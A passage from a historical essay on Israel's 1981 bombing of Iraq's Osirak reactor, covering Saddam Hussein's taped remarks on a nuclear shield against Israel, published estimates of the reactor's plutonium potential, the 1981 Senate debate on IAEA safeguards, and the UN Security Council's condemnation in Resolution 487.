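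Forgery is a smaller worry. Saddam's government released doctored recordings for publicity, but Woods and colleagues think they make up a minuscule share of the collection. His advisers almost certainly assumed that someone was taping them, though they had no reason to expect that foreigners would ever listen. Translation caused more trouble. According to the Wilson Center's *Saddam Files*, contract linguists worked from tapes of very uneven quality and could not always tell who was speaking.

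David Palkki and Hal Brands, who interpreted the nuclear passages, had also helped to select them. Palkki was deputy director of the archive, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. Brands had assisted with research for *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010), an earlier selection prepared for the Pentagon. They knew the material as well as anyone outside Iraq, but other scholars have had only limited means of checking whether the unreleased tapes support the same interpretation.

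### A bomb to make a long war possible

On 3 June 1978 Saddam, not yet president but already running the country, lectured military officials at al-Bakr University on the army's role in the conflict with Israel. He asked what Arab armies would do if Israel threatened them with an atomic bomb as they advanced. He said they would stop if they didn't have "the atom", and "for that reason they should have the atom". If Iraq had a bomb too, it would answer the threat with one of its own and "make the conventional armies fight without using the atom". Brands and Palkki quote the passage in their essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

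Saddam came back to the idea on 27 March 1979, when senior Ba'athists met to discuss how to punish Egypt for making peace with Israel. The Wilson Center has put the full translation online as *Revolutionary Command Council Meeting after the Baghdad Conference of 1979*. Saddam said that Iraq must press its Soviet friends to understand "our need for one weapon". Iraq would use it on Israeli civilians only if Israel attacked civilians in Iraq or Syria. With that protection, he said, Arab armies could fight a long war, take land "meter by meter" and "drown the enemy with rivers of blood". He talked of twelve months of continuous fighting and fifty thousand Arab dead. He was describing a later war, "not this year, and not in the next five years".

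Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, find a strategy in these remarks. Saddam wanted a nuclear deterrent so that he could start a conventional war against Israel. Israel was the only state in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, so it could halt a successful Arab offensive by threatening to use them. An Iraqi bomb would cancel that threat, because each side could then devastate the other. Israel would have to fight with conventional forces, and in a long war the Arab states would benefit from their larger populations and economies. Saddam usually described the goal as recovering the land that Israel had occupied in 1967, though he sometimes spoke of destroying Israel altogether.

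Brands and Palkki conclude that Saddam's own words justify a preventive strike much better than anything Israeli officials could have said in 1981. This is persuasive as a judgment about his purposes, but neither the passage quoted from the lecture nor the 1979 transcript mentions Osirak. In 1979 Saddam was hoping to get his weapon from Moscow, which was unlikely to provide it. Cigar (2011), in *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision*, reports that the Soviet government had long refused to give Iraq any nuclear help that Iraq could divert to weapons. In 1975 Moscow insisted on international controls over a more advanced reactor, and Iraq then turned to France. It is reasonable to infer that Saddam saw the French reactor as another way to get a bomb, but he does not say so in the quoted passage or the transcript.

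He also never names the "one weapon". Three minutes of the tape are blank just before he begins to describe the war, and he could have meant a long-range missile, which would also have let Iraq hit Israeli civilians. A nuclear weapon is much more likely, because he makes the same argument in the lecture and says "the atom" there. The two published English versions of the 1979 tape also differ. In one, Saddam wants a war lasting "long months and not just weeks", and in the other, he wants the planning to take months. The difference does not affect the main point, because he goes on to describe a year of fighting, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single translated phrase.

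Saddam's argument that the war was distant and first required a special weapon was also convenient given his audience. The translator concluded from the way one speaker addressed him that this was a pan-Arab party meeting with non-Iraqis present, and two of the speakers had Levantine or Palestinian accents. They were pressing Iraq to do more, and the argument let Saddam sound fierce when he was not ready to fight. It was probably more than an excuse, though, because he had made the same argument to military officials nine months earlier, when there were no foreign guests to put off.

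Near the end of the meeting, Saddam described a war that fits the strategy less well. He said that once Arab forces overlooked the Sea of Galilee, the Americans would threaten them with an atomic bomb, and Iraq would then stop, hold its ground and wait for circumstances to change. So he did not think one weapon would let him ignore every nuclear threat, and he seems to have preferred a limited advance to a gamble on total victory.

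Brands and Palkki admit that Saddam was an amateur strategist. He never worked out how Iraq would supply large forces so far from home, whether Syria and Jordan would join in, or why Israel would wait to see where an Arab army meant to stop. His premise was also doubtful, since Egypt and Syria had attacked Israeli forces in 1973 without a bomb of their own. But a bad plan could still have led to war, since Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 with little or no preparation.

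He later acted on a similar theory, with chemical weapons as the deterrent. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles with conventional warheads at Israel. Saddam had predicted that the Israelis would respond with conventional weapons, because Iraq could use "the other warheads" if they escalated. This is the best evidence that he took the idea of a shield seriously. It is weaker evidence that he would have started a war behind a nuclear shield, because a coalition was already bombing Iraq when he fired the missiles, and he probably hoped to split it by drawing Israel in.

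### Deterrence, Iran and prestige

Many scholars assume that states seek nuclear weapons mainly to protect themselves. Cigar comes closer to that view of Iraq than Brands and Palkki do, though he published in the same summer and was not answering them. He adapts a scheme by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which states want the bomb because of foreign threats, domestic politics, or its value as a symbol of modernity. According to Cigar, Iraq originally wanted the bomb to deter Israel, which already had one, and Iran, which seemed to be working towards one under the Shah.

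People who had worked for Saddam disagreed about which enemy he most wanted a nuclear weapon against. Imad Khadduri, a nuclear scientist, said it was mainly to deter Israel. His colleague Asad al-Khafaji thought Saddam really meant it for Iran, the Gulf states and even dissident Iraqis, whatever he said about Israel. Tariq Aziz, a senior official throughout Saddam's rule, said Saddam wanted it to guarantee his legacy and to compete with "powerful antagonistic neighbors". After 2003, American interrogators could have asked Saddam how he might have used a nuclear weapon, but apparently none did.

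Aziz's mention of a legacy suggests that prestige was one motive. Saddam saw himself as the heir to Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president who had led the Arab nationalist movement, and thought that major leaders had nuclear weapons. He promised Jafar Jafar, who ran Iraq's nuclear programme, a solid gold statue of himself if he succeeded. A bomb would also have pleased the army, from which Saddam had most reason to fear a coup, and neither prestige nor the army's support required a war with Israel.

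The recordings made after the raid sound more defensive than the earlier remarks. In a conversation in about mid-June 1981, Saddam discussed Israel as a nuclear and cultural threat, and in another he suspected that some "international party" had colluded in the attack. Late in the year, he and his advisers discussed civil defence and how to get a suitable deterrent against Israel and Iran, according to the contents list of the 2010 survey. He probably said in that discussion that Iraqis needed protection so that scientific progress in Iran and Israel would not hold them "hostage". He also explained why he was pursuing nuclear weapons in the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack*, which the archive dates to October 1981.

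A leader whose reactor has just been bombed will naturally talk about protection, so these tapes are weaker evidence of his motives in 1979 than the earlier ones. Their dates are also approximate, and the titles can mislead. *Saddam and Senior Iraqi Officials Discussing the Conflict with Iran* refers to a recent attack on Osirak, but it dates from 1 October 1980, so the attack was the Iranian raid of the day before.

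Defensive and aggressive motives are compatible. Cigar describes Iraq's thinking as "aggressive deterrence", meaning that a bomb would have protected Iraq while it acted more boldly abroad. His disagreement with Brands and Palkki is therefore mostly about what came first and how much weight to give Iran. Fear also did not make Saddam peaceful. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) argues that by the summer of 1990 Iraqi leaders sincerely believed in an American-led plot against them and thought Kuwait's rulers were part of it. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. For Israel in 1981, an Iraqi bomb might have been no less dangerous if Saddam wanted it out of fear rather than ambition.

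The Algemeiner's *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents* (2012) generalised from Iraq to Iran, using the tapes against the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who had argued that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's and stabilise the region. Brands and Palkki are more careful, writing that the Iraqi case does not refute the view that some or even most states want nuclear weapons mainly for defence. Although Saddam's private plans are good evidence about him, they are poor evidence about Iran's government thirty years later.

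### Why a threat is weak evidence

Israel was right about Saddam's hostile purpose, even though the quotation Begin read out was unsupported and Iraq publicly denied wanting a bomb. Saddam's authentic public threats would not have revealed his private plan either. In August 1980 he talked publicly of destroying Tel Aviv with bombs, but he had told colleagues that he would hold a nuclear weapon in reserve while conventional armies fought over the Golan Heights. A careful reader of the Iraqi press in June 1981 could have confirmed his well-known hatred of Israel, but could not have learned how a nuclear weapon fitted into his plans.

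Saddam understood that other governments discount speeches. At the meeting in March 1979 he complained that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had objected to an Iraqi broadcast calling any ruler who sided with Egypt a traitor. He had ordered the foreign ministry to summon their ambassadors and tell them that this was not "just a speech". He added that Iraq would now admit on the radio to arming opponents of Sudan's government, which it had previously kept quiet. He was trying to make adversaries believe him when he might be bluffing, a problem that theorists of bargaining between states have studied at length.

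Those theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, is not bound by it, and cannot be checked on it. Cheap talk can be informative between people who want the same outcome, such as two drivers agreeing which way to swerve. Between enemies it often tells them little, because a state with no weapons programme may make threats to look strong, while a state that has one may deny it to keep its foreign suppliers and avoid an attack. Saddam had reasons both to threaten and to deny in 1980, when he wanted Arab admiration and French uranium. His denials were also cheap talk, so Israel had little reason to be reassured by them.

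A costly signal is a statement or act that a bluffer would not find worthwhile. Suppose a threat does harm *c* to the state that makes it, and brings a benefit of *b* to a bluffer and *B* to a state that means it. If *c* is more than *b* but less than *B*, only the serious state will make the threat, so an observer can tell the two apart. If *c* is less than both, both will make it, and the observer learns nothing.

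A government can bear the burden of a threat immediately, as when it mobilises its army, or later, as when voters or generals punish its leader for breaking a public promise. The remark about Tel Aviv placed little burden of either kind on Saddam, because he moved no troops, set no date and faced no voters. Openly admitting to arms shipments was riskier, because it invited Sudan to retaliate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a sense of how little a cheap threat should change an estimate. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Imagine 100 hostile governments, of which an analyst thinks that 30 are seeking a bomb. If 80 per cent of the bomb-seekers make violent public threats, that is 24 governments. If 60 per cent of the other 70 do so as well, that is another 42. So of the 66 governments that make threats, 24 are seeking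 a bomb:

P(seeking a bomb, given a threat) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36 per cent

Hearing the threat raises the estimate only from 30 per cent to about 36, because governments without a bomb programme make threats almost as often as those with one. A government that finds a 36 per cent chance of a nuclear-armed enemy intolerable would probably have found 30 per cent intolerable too, so it would be acting mainly on the stakes and what it already believed.

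A ruler who threatens Israel once for the applause will do it again for the same reason, so an eighth threat adds almost no evidence to the first. An analyst who treated eight such threats as independent pieces of evidence would, by the same arithmetic, wrongly raise the estimate from 30 per cent to about 81. The list of eight Iraqi statements that circulated in Washington encouraged this error even before anyone checked whether they were genuine.

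A statement is more informative if governments that are not seeking a bomb would rarely make it. Suppose that 40 per cent of bomb-seekers would say a certain thing, but only 10 per cent of other governments would. Hearing it would raise the estimated chance that a government is seeking a bomb from 30 per cent to about 63 per cent, even though most bomb-seekers never say it. A head of state's plain admission that a particular reactor was for weapons would be such a statement. In 1980 it could have led France to withhold fuel and given Israel an excuse to attack, so Saddam would have had little reason to make it if it were false. Had the line from *al-Thawra* been real, it would have justified much of the weight that Begin put on it.

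The analyst also has to allow for misquotation. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a report of such an admission would appear even if nobody had made one, the estimate rises only to about 44 per cent instead of 63. The more a case depends on one remarkable sentence, the more it is worth taking a few days to find the original newspaper.

Privacy makes a statement more credible, but only if the speaker has no reason to impress his listeners. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, recalled that Saddam used to tell him "I have nuclear weapons" when he had "zilch". Mubarak felt that Saddam had deceived him over Kuwait and may have embellished the story, but if it is roughly true, Saddam could bluff in private too. Saddam's 1978 lecture is better evidence than a boast to a rival president, because he was explaining to his own officers how they would fight. Orders, budgets and recruitment are better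 still, because they use up money and people and may leave traces that an outsider can check.

Cigar reports one such approach from before the raid. Husayn al-Shahristani, a nuclear scientist, was in prison in June 1980 when the head of intelligence and the director of Iraq's nuclear agency visited him. By his account, they offered to free him if he would work on an atomic bomb. The story depends on the memory of a man Saddam kept in prison for more than a decade. If it is accurate, Israel would have learned more from that conversation than from all eight quotations, because the officials had nobody to impress and were trying to hire someone to do the work.

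## What the reactor could have produced, and what inspectors would have seen

However much Saddam wanted a bomb, he needed several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium to build one. French engineers had designed Osirak's reactor model for research, so the Israeli government's statement that Osirak was "designed to produce atomic bombs" is wrong if taken literally. But a reactor supplies neutrons to whatever its operators put inside it, so the design does not settle what Iraq could have made there or whether anyone would have noticed.

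### The reactor and its laboratories

Osirak was a materials test reactor of the swimming-pool type. Its core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which cooled the fuel and slowed the neutrons. Engineers use such reactors to test how metals and fuels swell or weaken under an intense stream of neutrons. They put samples in and take them out frequently, so even a camera above the pool may not show whether a sample is steel or uranium.

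A more powerful reactor can make more plutonium, and sources differ on Osirak's power, with some giving 40 megawatts of heat and others 70. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), explains that the model could produce 70, but that a heavy-water moderator attached to Iraq's version would have held it to 40.

The fuel came as thin plates, each with about 13 grams of highly enriched uranium in 220 grams of aluminium. Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service, whose memos the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed, estimated that a full core would contain 12 to 15 kilograms of uranium. He expected the operators to replace about a third of it every three weeks.

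Italy supplied the laboratories next to the reactor. They included a radiochemistry laboratory, a pilot plant for reprocessing, a line for making uranium fuel, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. Iraq had also bought about 100 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate of natural uranium, from Portugal, although Osirak did not run on natural uranium. Herbert Kouts, head of nuclear energy at Brookhaven National Laboratory, replied "I cannot think of any" when the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations asked him for a reason Iraq might want so much yellowcake.

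Kouts testified on 19 June 1981 with Robert Selden, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Selden said many reactors were far better than Osirak for making plutonium. Kouts said he would not have picked it for a secret programme, because its owner had to keep importing enriched uranium, which attracts attention. Iraq had asked France for a different type, a gas-graphite reactor that, according to Reiter, could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France had refused. Among reactors that needed enriched uranium, Kouts thought Osirak "a pretty good one to choose". He also thought it far too large for Iraq's level of research, but said a country might buy such a reactor for show, as many keep unprofitable national airlines.

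### Taking the uranium from the fuel

The shortest route to a bomb was to take fresh fuel, extract the uranium from the aluminium and turn it into metal. By June 1981 France had delivered about 12.5 kilograms of uranium, containing about 11.6 kilograms of U-235. That was less than half the IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kilograms of U-235. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that one bomb could be made.

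France planned to supply about 72 kilograms of uranium in all, containing about 67 kilograms of U-235, or almost three significant quantities. But Iraq would not have had all of it as fresh fuel at once, because the reactor would have used up part of each delivery before the next arrived, and France intended to take the spent fuel back. The shipment of 90 kilograms of fuel rods that reportedly changed Yigael Yadin's mind is hard to reconcile with these figures. If 90 kilograms was the weight of the fuel plates including their aluminium, they held only about 5 kilograms of uranium.

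Donnelly assumed Iraq would need two fresh cores for one bomb. If Iraq had already built everything else, it could then have finished the weapon in a few weeks or months. He did not think Iraq could plausibly divert that much fuel. The French government also said it would make the fresh fuel radioactive enough to require remote handling, which would slow anyone trying to extract the uranium.

Even Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector who became the best-known critic of safeguards at Osirak, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that inspectors could track both fresh and spent fuel "very well" by counting the pieces and testing them to make sure that none was a dummy. NonProArchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarises a British telegram of December 1981, which reported that two IAEA inspectors had recently had unrestricted access to Tuwaitha and had found the radioactive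 material intact in an underground cellar.

Inspectors who count fuel can detect a theft, but they cannot stop a government from seizing the fuel openly. Iraq planned such a seizure in 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. According to Reiter, the French fuel alone was too little, so the plan combined it with about 14 kilograms of less enriched uranium from elsewhere.

### Making plutonium

The other route had more steps. Iraq would have had to convert yellowcake into uranium metal or oxide, shape it into targets, and place them inside the core or in a layer around it, called a blanket. After irradiation, technicians would have moved the targets to the hot cells for reprocessing. A test reactor suits this in one respect, because its operators can remove targets early, before they build up much plutonium-240, an isotope that makes a bomb harder to design.

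Reiter collected many of the published estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The other estimates in the table come from the Senate hearing.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Assumptions or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, routine case | 1 kg at most | Normal research, with all observers fooled |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg, or up to 10 kg with a blanket | The CIA thought Iraq could hardly hide a blanket |
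| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | About 2 kg | An internal Iraqi estimate |
| France | About 4 kg | |
| Israel | About 8 kg | |
| Congressional Research Service, maximum case | 6 to 10 kg, conceivably 20 | The reactor does nothing else |
| US State Department | Up to 10 kg | 300 days a year at full power, extra fuel, no detection |
| University of Maryland study, cited by Richter | 17 to 24 kg | Iraq adds pumps and cooling equipment |
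| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | Reiter considers this much too high |

The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how the reactor would be run. Ordinary research would produce very little plutonium, while the higher figures are for a reactor used only to make plutonium. Output also depends on the reactor's power. A reactor uses roughly one gram of U-235 a day for each megawatt of heat, so in 300 days it would use about 12 kilograms at 40 megawatts and 21 at 70. Donnelly assumed that every two fissions would leave one spare neutron to turn an atom of U-238 into plutonium. On that assumption, Iraq could have made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year at 40 megawatts and 10 at 70, which matches his range for the maximum case.

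The Maryland figures would require about one spare neutron for every fission, or twice as many, even at 70 megawatts. Richter used them in his prepared statement but did not expect Iraq to reach them. Under questioning he said that the French might notice the necessary changes to the reactor, and that about one bomb a year was much more likely. He expected Iraq to need several years before it could produce any plutonium, and perhaps one or two more to make a weapon.

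Estimates of how much plutonium a bomb requires also vary. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms. Donnelly used 5 kilograms for a sophisticated design and 15 for a simple one, then doubled both because some material is always tied up in the workshops. He calculated that if Iraq kept the reactor in routine use, it would need 10 to 30 years to collect enough for one bomb. If it ran the reactor only for plutonium and had everything else ready, it might have a sophisticated bomb within two years, or a simple one in somewhat longer. He thought this unlikely because Iraq would have to succeed at every step and escape detection throughout.

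According to a State Department calculation that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations also printed, Iraq would have had to make and reprocess 150 to 200 uranium targets, weighing 5 to 7 tonnes in total, to produce up to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Iraq had bought enough yellowcake for more than ten years at that rate, but the department thought the country did not yet have the equipment to make or reprocess so many targets. Richter believed that the Italian laboratories covered every step. Both may have been right, because a pilot plant can teach technicians how to separate plutonium without being able to handle tonnes of uranium a year.

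### Richter's testimony and the reply

Under IAEA safeguards in 1981, inspectors checked the material that a state had declared, but they had no right to search the country for more.

Richter resigned from the agency on 16 June to testify against this arrangement. He was the only American in the section that covered Iraq, although he had never been there. He asked the senators to imagine themselves as inspectors assigned to Osirak. They would have to come from the Soviet Union, another Eastern bloc country or possibly France. Only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976, and a Frenchman Iraq had recently approved had not yet gone. The senators would have to give several weeks' notice and apply for a visa. At the reactor they would count the fuel and look into the pool for the blue glow that surrounds a working core. They could not enter the Italian laboratories unless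 Iraq declared nuclear material inside. They also could not ask where the yellowcake was, because the rules did not yet cover uranium in that form.

Inspectors would be away for about four months between visits. Richter argued that Iraq could irradiate its targets during that time and clear them out of the reactor within days, before the inspectors returned, and that no cameras would record it. He said the inspectors would fill in a standard report and try to forget that they had been party to "a very misleading process".

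Senator Alan Cranston had obtained internal IAEA memos that partly supported Richter. A March 1981 memo described "technically feasible" ways of diverting plutonium and expressed doubt that some member states would accept the inspections needed to detect them. On 3 June, four days before the raid, the head of one safeguards division objected to a proposal that the agency look for clandestine plants. He wrote that if the agency tried to negotiate on that basis, the state concerned "would laugh their heads off". Richter said the division head was probably worried about offending countries such as Japan and West Germany, which nobody suspected of cheating. The State Department described the memos as the preliminary views of a few individuals.

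The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed a written reply to Richter under the heading "IAEA comments". The reply's wording suggests that American officials wrote it, and they added that the IAEA had confirmed their description of its procedures. They agreed with Richter that Osirak could in theory make significant amounts of plutonium, that counting fuel would not reveal it, and that a staff shortage had kept the IAEA from inspecting as often as it should. But they wrote that he had left out an essential condition, an uninterrupted supply of French fuel to Iraq.

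They also corrected his claim that Iraq's agreement limited the IAEA to three inspections a year. The agreement allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each of the two French reactors, including unannounced visits, and special inspections if those were not enough. The agency had done little so far because Iraq held less than a significant quantity of enriched uranium and the reactor had never run. It was still working out detailed arrangements for an operating reactor and was considering cameras.

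Richter was therefore describing the system as it stood, while the officials were describing what they expected it to become. Their strongest point was about fuel, and they were right that he had misstated the limit on inspections. They were less convincing about surprise visits, since an inspector's visa application would give Iraq warning. They also correctly pointed out that Iraq would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it put nuclear material in the Italian laboratories without declaring it, but a government making a bomb in secret would be breaking the treaty anyway.

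Kouts, who defended the IAEA, accepted that clever cheating could defeat its accounts, but he expected people at the site to notice other signs. The targets might generate a tenth as much heat as the core, so they would need their own cooling system. Technicians would have to carry them to the hot cells in heavy shielded containers, and reprocessing would release radioactive traces into the environment.

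In *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), Gruemm defended the IAEA after the raid. He had received the March memo, and American officials credited him and his staff with improving the agency's procedures. He wrote that the IAEA had prepared for problems as serious as a detected diversion or a false alarm, neither of which had happened, but had never imagined that someone would bomb a reactor it was inspecting.

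Begin described a cruder form of concealment, a secret chamber 40 metres (about 131 feet) beneath the reactor where Iraq would make its bombs. The next day he changed the depth to 4 metres (about 13 feet). Senator Claiborne Pell remarked that this was not very far underground for a building of that size. Kouts thought the room probably did not exist, and that a bomb factory was unlikely to be put under a reactor. Richter had seen no such room in the design information and guessed that Begin meant the tunnel between the two reactors. Reiter mentions a neutron hall below the reactor, which may be a better explanation. In principle Iraq could have made some plutonium by irradiating uranium there, though less efficiently than in the core, but that is different from assembling bombs there.

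### The French precautions

French technicians would have been at Osirak as well as the IAEA's inspectors. In the week of the hearings, Americans learned of a secret agreement under which the technicians would stay until 1989. France and Iraq were to run the research programme jointly. Reiter writes that the technicians filed daily reports, and he cites one estimate that hundreds of foreigners worked at the site.

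France could also limit the fuel it supplied and was trying to switch to a different type. In the late 1970s it had developed Caramel, a fuel that it eventually enriched to only 7 per cent, too little for a bomb. Iraq refused it, and because Caramel was not yet on the market, France kept to the original contract and sent highly enriched uranium in 1980. By December 1981 France had decided to insist on Caramel for any replacement reactor. Reiter suspects that it would have done so even without the raid, since President Mitterrand wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, but Israel could not have counted on this when it attacked in June.

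The war with Iran had already tested these arrangements. After the Iranian attack of September 1980, Iraq kept the IAEA out for several months, saying that the damaged site was unsafe. Cranston told the hearing that the French had gone home for more than six months and so could not fully monitor the site. Reiter writes that some stayed and still had access to the fuel. The inspectors accounted for all the uranium when they returned. Iraq had been able to shut inspectors out with a plausible excuse, but it had not used the opportunity to take the fuel.

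### If Iraq had deceived or expelled the inspectors

Reiter gives three reasons why Osirak would not soon have yielded a bomb. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, inspections would probably have exposed any attempt, and exposure would have led France to stop supplying fuel. The obvious objection is that Saddam could have fooled the inspectors or thrown them out.

The reactor's poor design would not have protected Israel for long if nobody was watching, because Iraq could then have devoted the whole reactor to plutonium. Donnelly estimated that this would take about two years, assuming that Iraq could do everything else. His estimate of 10 to 30 years, published by the Congressional Research Service, was for a reactor doing ordinary research, but Reiter cites it as if it described the most likely way for Iraq to cheat. Technical trouble would probably have added to the two years.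 Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, later wrote that the reactor's aluminium pipes had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to repair.

Reiter is confident that plutonium production would have been detected, mainly because it required so much activity. To make enough for one bomb, Iraqi technicians would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times, each rod about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. They would also have had to rearrange the core and falsify the operating records. Inspectors who came every few months might have missed this, but the French could hardly have missed it if they were working there every day. Richter suggested that Iraq might have kept them out of the Italian buildings. Kouts answered that they would still have seen the shielded containers and the control-room charts that recorded how the reactor was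 running.

Iraqi scientists gave conflicting accounts of whether they could have cheated. In 1998, Khidhir Hamza and the former weapons inspector David Albright wrote that Iraq had believed it could remove undeclared uranium between inspections and defeat the cameras. In 2003, Hamza said that it "was difficult to cheat using that reactor". Other Iraqis and former inspectors have accused Hamza of exaggerating his role. Imad Khadduri called the idea of making plutonium at Osirak "delusional", but he claimed that Iraq had no weapons programme before the raid, which several of his colleagues contradict.

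Iraq's later behaviour confirms Richter's view that the IAEA could miss what a state did not declare. In the 1980s Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted IAEA inspectors to Tuwaitha and hid a much larger weapons programme from them. The programme's head, Jafar Jafar, reportedly advised Saddam to stay in the treaty and "learn how to deceive them". This is weaker evidence about Osirak, because Iraq did the later work away from declared reactors and without hundreds of French technicians in the building.

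Expelling the inspectors and the French would have removed the people who could detect plutonium production, but it would also have cut off Iraq's supply of fuel. Kouts estimated that the reactor would need 100 to 200 kilograms of enriched uranium a year to keep making plutonium. The 12.5 kilograms that Iraq had in June 1981 were enough for about one core. On Donnelly's assumptions, including that operators replace fuel after using about 30 per cent of its U-235, that core would have yielded less than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Even the 72 kilograms that France planned to deliver would have yielded only about 10 kilograms, enough for one bomb or possibly two. Khadduri gave no figures but also wrote that the limited supply of fuel would have defeated any attempt to expel the foreigners and run the reactor alone.

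The fuel supply is therefore the best of Reiter's three reasons, because it does not depend on catching Iraq in time. But a French embargo could not have recovered plutonium that Iraq had already separated, so several years of successful cheating before a break with Paris would have been more dangerous than an early expulsion. The argument also depends on France being willing to lose an oil-rich customer, or on Iraq being unable to find another supplier.

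Israel may not have known how much control France had kept. As far as Richter knew, no one had told the IAEA about the secret agreement, and Cranston said Israel was apparently unaware of it. Senator Paul Sarbanes told the hearing that an agreement known only to France and Iraq could not have affected anyone else's judgment of the danger. Richter asked why France, if it had taken such a useful precaution, had kept it secret instead of relieving the world's anxiety.

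## How the Security Council and lawyers judged the strike

Most members of the UN Security Council thought Israel had broken the law even if it was right about the reactor, so the Council did not need to settle how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Blum, Israel's ambassador, argued about that at length, and Uganda's delegate complained that he spoke as if the Council had met to decide whether Iraq could build a bomb. In the Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), the Philippine delegate was willing to suppose that Iraq had designed the reactor for bombs and was about to start it. He still found the attack contrary to the UN Charter, the treaty that binds every UN member.

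The Council held nine meetings on Iraq's complaint and heard more than 50 speakers. On 19 June 1981, twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members, including the United States, voted to condemn it.

### What the Council decided

The UN Security Council judged the strike in *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The preamble notes that Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and had accepted safeguards, which the IAEA said it had applied satisfactorily. It also notes that Israel had not joined the treaty. It then quotes Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state.

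The Council strongly condemned the attack in paragraph 1 as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of the norms of international conduct. In paragraph 2 it called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof" in the future, and so rejected the Begin doctrine as well as the raid.

In paragraph 3 of its resolution, the Council called the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards system. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, had told members that morning that Israel, a country outside the treaty, had evidently not trusted his agency's findings and had in effect attacked the safeguards too. A state has less reason to admit inspectors if a neighbour may bomb it anyway. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called it a tragedy that neither signing the treaty nor accepting inspection had protected Iraq, according to the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting*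 (1981). But Eklund could vouch only for what his inspectors had found so far, and the Council did not address the gaps that Richter was describing to senators in Washington the same day.

In paragraph 4 the Council recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It did not declare Iraq's own programme peaceful, although several speakers had done so. Developing countries cared about this paragraph for reasons that had little to do with Israel. Blum had asked why a country with so much oil needed a reactor. Mexico's delegate, Porfirio Muñoz Ledo, replied that treating a nation only as an oil producer revived the old caricature of the banana republic.

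In paragraph 5, the Council called on Israel "urgently" to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Blum replied that some of the Council's permanent members had not met such demands either, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind them. He was right, since neither France nor China had joined it.

The Council stated in paragraph 6 that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", but named no sum, deadline or procedure. Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, had supported the idea while admitting that nobody was likely to carry it out. In paragraph 7 the Council only asked the Secretary-General to report on progress.

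Iraq and many other states had wanted sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Council to impose compulsory measures such as embargoes. The Council imposed none. It also avoided the word "aggression", which the Mexican, Spanish and Ugandan delegates had used. A formal finding of aggression is one of the grounds for acting under Chapter VII, so the word would have made sanctions easier to demand. Hammadi, Iraq's foreign minister, blamed the American veto. Tunisia's delegate said the decision fell far short of matching the seriousness of the attack, and Uganda's said he had supported the text partly because Iraq could accept it.

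In its resolution, the Council mentioned neither Iraq's threats against Israel nor self-defence, Israel's legal justification for the raid. The members must have rejected that justification, since they found a clear violation, but they did not explain why in the resolution and gave different reasons in the debate.

### When a state may strike first

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state keeps its "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before it is attacked, which they call anticipatory self-defence. Some read "if an armed attack occurs" literally. Others think "inherent" refers to an older customary right, which the drafters meant to preserve.

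The usual definition of that older right comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that Canadian rebels were using in 1837 to fight the colonial government. Troops from Canada crossed into the United States and set the ship adrift, and it was wrecked on Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers derive two requirements from this exchange, that the danger be imminent and that peaceful means be unavailable, and they add that the response must be proportionate.

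Spain, Mexico and Uganda read Article 51 literally. Spain's delegate said the Charter did not allow a state to set itself up as "judge, party and policeman" over another. Mexico's delegate, Muñoz Ledo, argued that the Charter had abolished preventive war because the idea had let powerful states decide for themselves what threatened them.

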